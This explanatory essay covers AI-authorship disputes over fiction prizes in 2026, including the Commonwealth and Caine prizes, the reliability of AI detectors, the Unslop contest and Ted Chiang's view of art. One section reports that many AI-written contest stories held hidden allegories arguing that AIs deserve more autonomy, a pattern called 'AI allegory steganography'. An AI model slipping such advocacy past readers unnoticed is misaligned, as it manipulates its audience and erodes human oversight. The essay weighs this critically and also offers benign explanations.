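The 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize, for unpublished stories of 2,000 to 5,000 words, drew 7,806 entries. The literary magazine Granta published the five regional winners on its website on 12 May. The Caribbean winner was "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad. In the story, a poor farmer named Vishnu becomes obsessed with a young woman who works in the village rum shack. He plans to kill his wife by tricking her into falling down a well in a hidden grove, but the plan fails. The judge for the region, Sharma Taylor, called Nazir's language "sublime" and praised the imagery and voice, according to the Commonwealth Foundation's *Revisit the 2026 prize*.

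Within a week, readers were saying that a chatbot had written the story. One of the first was Nabeel Qureshi, an AI researcher, who gave his reasons in an essay for the New Statesman. The story often uses the pattern "Not X, not Y, but Z". Its similes, such as "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink", seem to make sense until one thinks about them. Things in the story also hum, as they do in the story about AI and grief that Sam Altman published in 2025.

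Four AI detectors gave contradictory results for the story, according to Newswav's *AI scandal engulfs prestigious short story prize* (2026), a repost of a report by The Independent. Pangram and Grammarly rated it 100% AI-generated, GPTZero rated it entirely human, and QuillBot estimated a 0% likelihood of AI authorship. Pangram also flagged the winner for Canada and Europe, by John Edward DeMicoli, as fully AI-generated, and the winner for Asia, by Sharon Aruparayil, as partly AI-generated. Aruparayil denied using AI at any stage and sent the foundation time-stamped documents.

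Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, had the chatbot Claude examine the story. Claude concluded that it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human" (Gibbs and Coto, 2026, *AI controversy swirls around writer from Trinidad and Tobago who won prize*). This is weak evidence, because nobody knows how often Claude would give the same answer about a story written by a person.

The best evidence for Pangram's reliability here comes from older winners of the same prize. A scientist at the company said that no winning story from before 2025 appeared to be by AI, according to Scroll.in. The prize has had five winners a year since 2012, so that means no false alarms in about 65 stories. A detector that wrongly flagged 4.5% of such stories would still have about a 1 in 20 chance of making no mistakes in 65, so the true rate is probably lower. But the company is defending its own product, and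 it may have trained the detector on some of those stories as examples of human writing.

Even if a detector wrongly flags only a small percentage of human stories, they can make up a large share of the stories it flags. Suppose AI wrote 10% of the stories under suspicion and the detector catches 90% of those. If it also flags 4.5% of the human stories, people will have written about 31% of the stories it flags. If it flags only 0.5% of the human stories, that share falls to about 5%. Kejera (2026) warns in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that detectors are biased against people who write non-standard English, which would make false flags more common for many entrants to this prize.

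The foundation refused to use AI detectors, partly because entrants had not agreed to have their unpublished work fed to them. Instead, it spent a month talking to the regional winners and examining their drafts, notes and time-stamped documents. On 22 June, Farook (2026) reported in *2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize Update* that the foundation was "satisfied that AI was not used". By then Granta had announced that it would no longer take part in outside publishing partnerships. On 30 June the foundation named Nazir the overall winner.

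Nazir said he wrote six or seven drafts, often dictating to his phone and refining each line before going on to the next. Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) quotes this account from Bangladesh's Daily Star. UnHerd (2026), an opinion piece that treats the allegation about the story as fact, reports that he admitted his author photograph "definitely had AI in it". That admission isn't evidence about how he wrote the story. The foundation has since postponed its next prize until January 2027 to review the rules.

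### What a disputed prize can show

Nobody has admitted that AI wrote "The Serpent in the Grove", and the only people known to have examined the drafts concluded that it didn't. If they were right, the story is evidence about critics rather than about what language models can do. New Statesman's *Don't blame AI for bad writing* (2026) complained that the story has no real characters and shows the failure of irony typical of all writing by language models. If Nazir wrote it, a person can write a story with these faults and still win the prize.

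If the allegation were true, the win would be less impressive for AI than it sounds, even though at least seven people read each winning story and the judges chose this one over thousands of others. Nobody knows how many other entries AI wrote. If it wrote a tenth of the entries in every region, and these were exactly as good as the rest, there would be a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) that at least one of the five regional winners was by AI. The entrant could also have plotted the story, chosen between versions and edited the result.

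Taylor mostly praised the language, which is little evidence of whether the plot surprised anyone. The judges found the prose precise and the hostile critics found it senseless, though both had read the same sentences, including one about a woman who "had the kind of walking that made benches become men". Expert judgement therefore doesn't settle what good writing is. Kejera's essay discusses a further charge, that the prize rewards a postcolonial formula. If it does, a writer could win by following the formula closely, without surprising the jury.

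Qureshi was also unimpressed by the story, and set a much higher standard. Machines have beaten the world chess champion, Qureshi wrote, but there is still no AI *Ulysses*. That is true, and an interesting point about the limits of models. It doesn't help the argument against them, because hardly any human writer has produced a *Ulysses*, and many people find the book hard to finish.

The same kind of dispute arose in October, after Simbarashe Kundizeza of Zimbabwe won the £10,000 Caine Prize for African Writing with "The Blue Fighter". The novelist and journalist Vauhini Vara reported in The Atlantic that Pangram had rated the story entirely AI-generated. Kundizeza denied using AI, and the chair of the prize told the BBC that the magazine should have investigated more before publishing (BBC, *Zimbabwean author denies using AI to write award-winning story*, 2026). After a review, the prize's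 trustees let the award stand and announced new measures against AI in submissions (Mutsaka, *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, 2026).

A Japanese case is more useful because the publisher itself accepted that AI had done most of the writing. AlphaPolis, which publishes light novels and manga, gave the grand prize in its fantasy contest to a novel about a hero whose modest skill is tidying up, and the novel also won the readers' choice award. According to a forum post, *Award-Winning AIs*, AlphaPolis then found that the book was predominantly AI-generated and cancelled the print edition and the manga. So a mostly machine-written novel seems to have pleased both a jury and ordinary readers. But a person could still have supplied the plot, and readers of this genre often want a familiar story.

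### A contest for openly machine-written stories

The Unslop contest of 2026 avoided the question of authorship by asking for fiction written by AI. "Slop" is a common insult for machine-made text and pictures. In *Adding Bits Beats AI Slop* (2025), Gwern Branwen defined it partly as material that is useless to the reader because it adds no information or aesthetic value. Gwern recommends putting in effort through search, careful prompting and strict selection.

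A company called Hyperstition organised the contest. It had just released 5,000 full-length AI-generated novels with friendly AI characters, hoping that future models trained on them would learn to be friendly too. Horst, who went on to reach the contest's semifinals, writes in *Machining Friction* that these novels are "not what you would call page-turning material". Gwern helped to launch the contest, and the *'fiction by AI' tag*, an index of AI fiction, lists Gwern as a co-author of its announcement, so Gwern's opinion of the entries is an insider's.

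The *'Unslop AI fiction contest' directory* holds 12 files from semifinalists, dated 30 April, and six from finalists, dated 6 June. Each entry carries the name of the person who got a model to write it. Gwern hoped entrants would do more than type a single request, for example by having models brainstorm and carrying ideas between sessions. Entrants were free to steer the model and choose among its outputs in their own ways, so a good entry is evidence about a person and a model working together.

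In the opening of the winning story, a foundation gave the narrator a heavy bronze medal for a life spent on "the preservation of feeling". A woman named June stood at the back and pointedly didn't clap. That night, the narrator lay down in the dark and "ate the day". This opening is better than most of the machine-written ones described so far, because it leaves readers wondering why June didn't clap and what it means to eat a day.

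Gwern thought the best entries were worth reading but not yet worth rereading, though careful editing might change that. The Common Reader's *The 2026 Hyperstition Unslop AI fiction writing contest*, a review by someone outside the contest, called the work "not slop, but it's also not especially good", and added that one could say the same of much human fiction. The reviewer had only just started reading. ChatGPT rated the stories very highly, as model judges tend to.

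### The hidden allegories

Comparing the contest entries with each other, Gwern noticed that many could be read as allegories about chatbots, usually about how powerless AIs are and why people ought to give them more autonomy. *2026 Unslop AI-Written Fiction Contest Results*, a post by networked on the forum Hacker News, quotes Gwern's list of examples, which includes "The Weight of a Witness" and "Last Call". Most judges had missed the allegories when they read the semifinalists. Gwern called the pattern "AI allegory steganography", after the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking one.

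The finding could help defenders of machine fiction. Every important detail in an allegory has to make sense both in the story and as part of a comment on something else. A model that kept this up for a whole story would show a kind of coherence that can't be measured by counting contradictions. One quality critics admire in serious fiction is a second meaning that most people miss on a first reading.

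But allegories are easy to find if you look for them. Gregor Samsa in *The Metamorphosis* supports his family without thanks, loses the power of speech and becomes a burden as soon as he stops being useful. Had Kafka's story been entered in the contest, a reader could have taken it for an allegory about a discontinued chatbot. One could test how much of the pattern is real by mixing the entries with human stories on similar subjects and asking readers who don't know the source of each story to look for the same allegory in all of them.

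The prompts may also have contributed to the allegories. If an entrant mentioned that the story was for a contest in AI-written fiction, that was an obvious cue for the model to write about AI. The organiser was also known for novels about friendly AIs. However, the entries had very different settings, from urban horror to martial-arts comedy, and none of the judges had expected the allegories.

Gwern's own explanation, which The Common Reader quotes, is that the models write well enough to meet the stated request, but small biases add up over many words and revisions and pull each story towards the chatbot's usual subjects. This is mode collapse again, in theme instead of plot. It implies less skill than the word "steganography" does, because nobody needs to have hidden the message or outwitted the readers who miss it.

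On this explanation, a single story could still have depth for its reader. Human authors have obsessions too, and The Common Reader points out how much human writing is about writing. Dickens kept returning to neglected children, and this didn't make *Great Expectations* shallower. But if the same secret meaning turns up in stories by different people using chatbots, it is like the bakery that GPT-4 kept adding to Kafka's street. The judges could enjoy the stories without noticing the theme, so the repetition didn't spoil this contest, but it would matter once readers had learned to expect it.

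### Chiang on choice and intention

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang denies that any of these results could show that a machine had made art. In "Why A.I. Isn't Going to Make Art", a 2024 New Yorker essay, he proposed that art "results from making a lot of choices". A writer makes a choice with almost every word, consciously or not, so a 10,000-word story takes about 10,000 choices. A person who types a 100-word prompt has made about 100. The model has to make the rest, and Chiang thinks it can do so only by averaging other writers' choices or imitating one writer, which makes the result bland or derivative.

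Chiang also argues that a language model intends nothing by its sentences because it has no feelings or desires. When a child says "I'm happy to see you", the words are far from original, but they matter because the child means them.

A good reply to the argument about choices is that people can make them after the model has written something. Chiang accepts this for pictures. The film director Bennett Miller generated more than 100,000 images with DALL-E 2, repeatedly revising his prompts, to arrive at the 20 in an exhibition, and Chiang doesn't deny that this was art. Gwern's remedy for slop rests on a similar idea, that a work's value is proportional to what somebody has put into it.

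How much a person contributes by selecting depends on how they select. Choosing one draft out of 1,000 amounts to about ten yes-or-no decisions, because ten such decisions can single out one of 1,024 things. Choosing among eight versions of each sentence in a 500-sentence story takes three decisions per sentence, or 1,500 in all, and requires reading only 4,000 sentences. Making that many decisions by choosing among finished drafts would require an impossible 2¹⁵⁰⁰ drafts. So an entrant in a contest like Unslop who worked line by line could meet Chiang's standard, while one who picked the better of two stories would have made only one decision and fallen far short of it.

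This reply defends the person's claim to be an artist, but it doesn't show that the model is one. A bolder reply is that the model makes choices too. For example, Qwen had the bride in the fable search in vain so that readers would stay uncertain. If a novelist had done that, we would call it a choice made for a reason. Chiang also counts choices that writers make unconsciously, so he can't reject the model's choices just because nobody was aware of making them.

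Chiang could still say that Qwen didn't want anything from its readers, which seems to be the real disagreement. If so, the number of choices matters much less than whether the thing that made them has desires. Barthes and Calvino would answer that readers can find meaning in words whoever or whatever produced them. Chiang could agree but reply that finding meaning in a text is different from being told something by somebody.

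A blind test could not settle whether a language model's story is art. If most readers preferred the story to one by Chekhov, Chiang could accept that result and still deny that the story is art, because his objection is about how it came to exist, which a blind test hides.

Blind tests can't refute this part of Chiang's view, but it also can't show that models are unable to write compelling fiction unless readers are gripped only by stories that somebody meant. The Villanova experiment counts against that assumption, because ChatGPT's stories did best when readers credited them to a person, so believing in an author was enough to produce the reaction.

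Experiments can test Chiang's prediction that the model's own choices will be bland. It held up fairly well for models given an ordinary prompt, since the experts in Chakrabarty's study mostly rejected their excerpts. It held up less well for the fine-tuned model, although Chiang might call that successful mimicry.

Vara, who later wrote about the Caine Prize, discussed that study in a New Yorker essay called "What If Readers Like A.I.-Generated Fiction?". The title's question is difficult for anyone who agrees with Chiang. If readers do like machine-written fiction, human writers can't rely on the market to protect them, and any defence of their work has to rest on something readers can't see on the page, such as the writer's intention.

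That defence could still work, because people care about many things they can't see, such as whether a letter from a friend is really from the friend. But it depends on readers knowing who wrote a story and caring who did. O'Sullivan (2026) argues in *AI can write prize-winning fiction. Now what?* that readers can no longer tell from the story alone. *The Written Word Is Having A Rough Week* (Defector, 2026), written in the first days of the Commonwealth scandal, presents a flood of machine-written books as less worrying than the possibility that people would stop caring.
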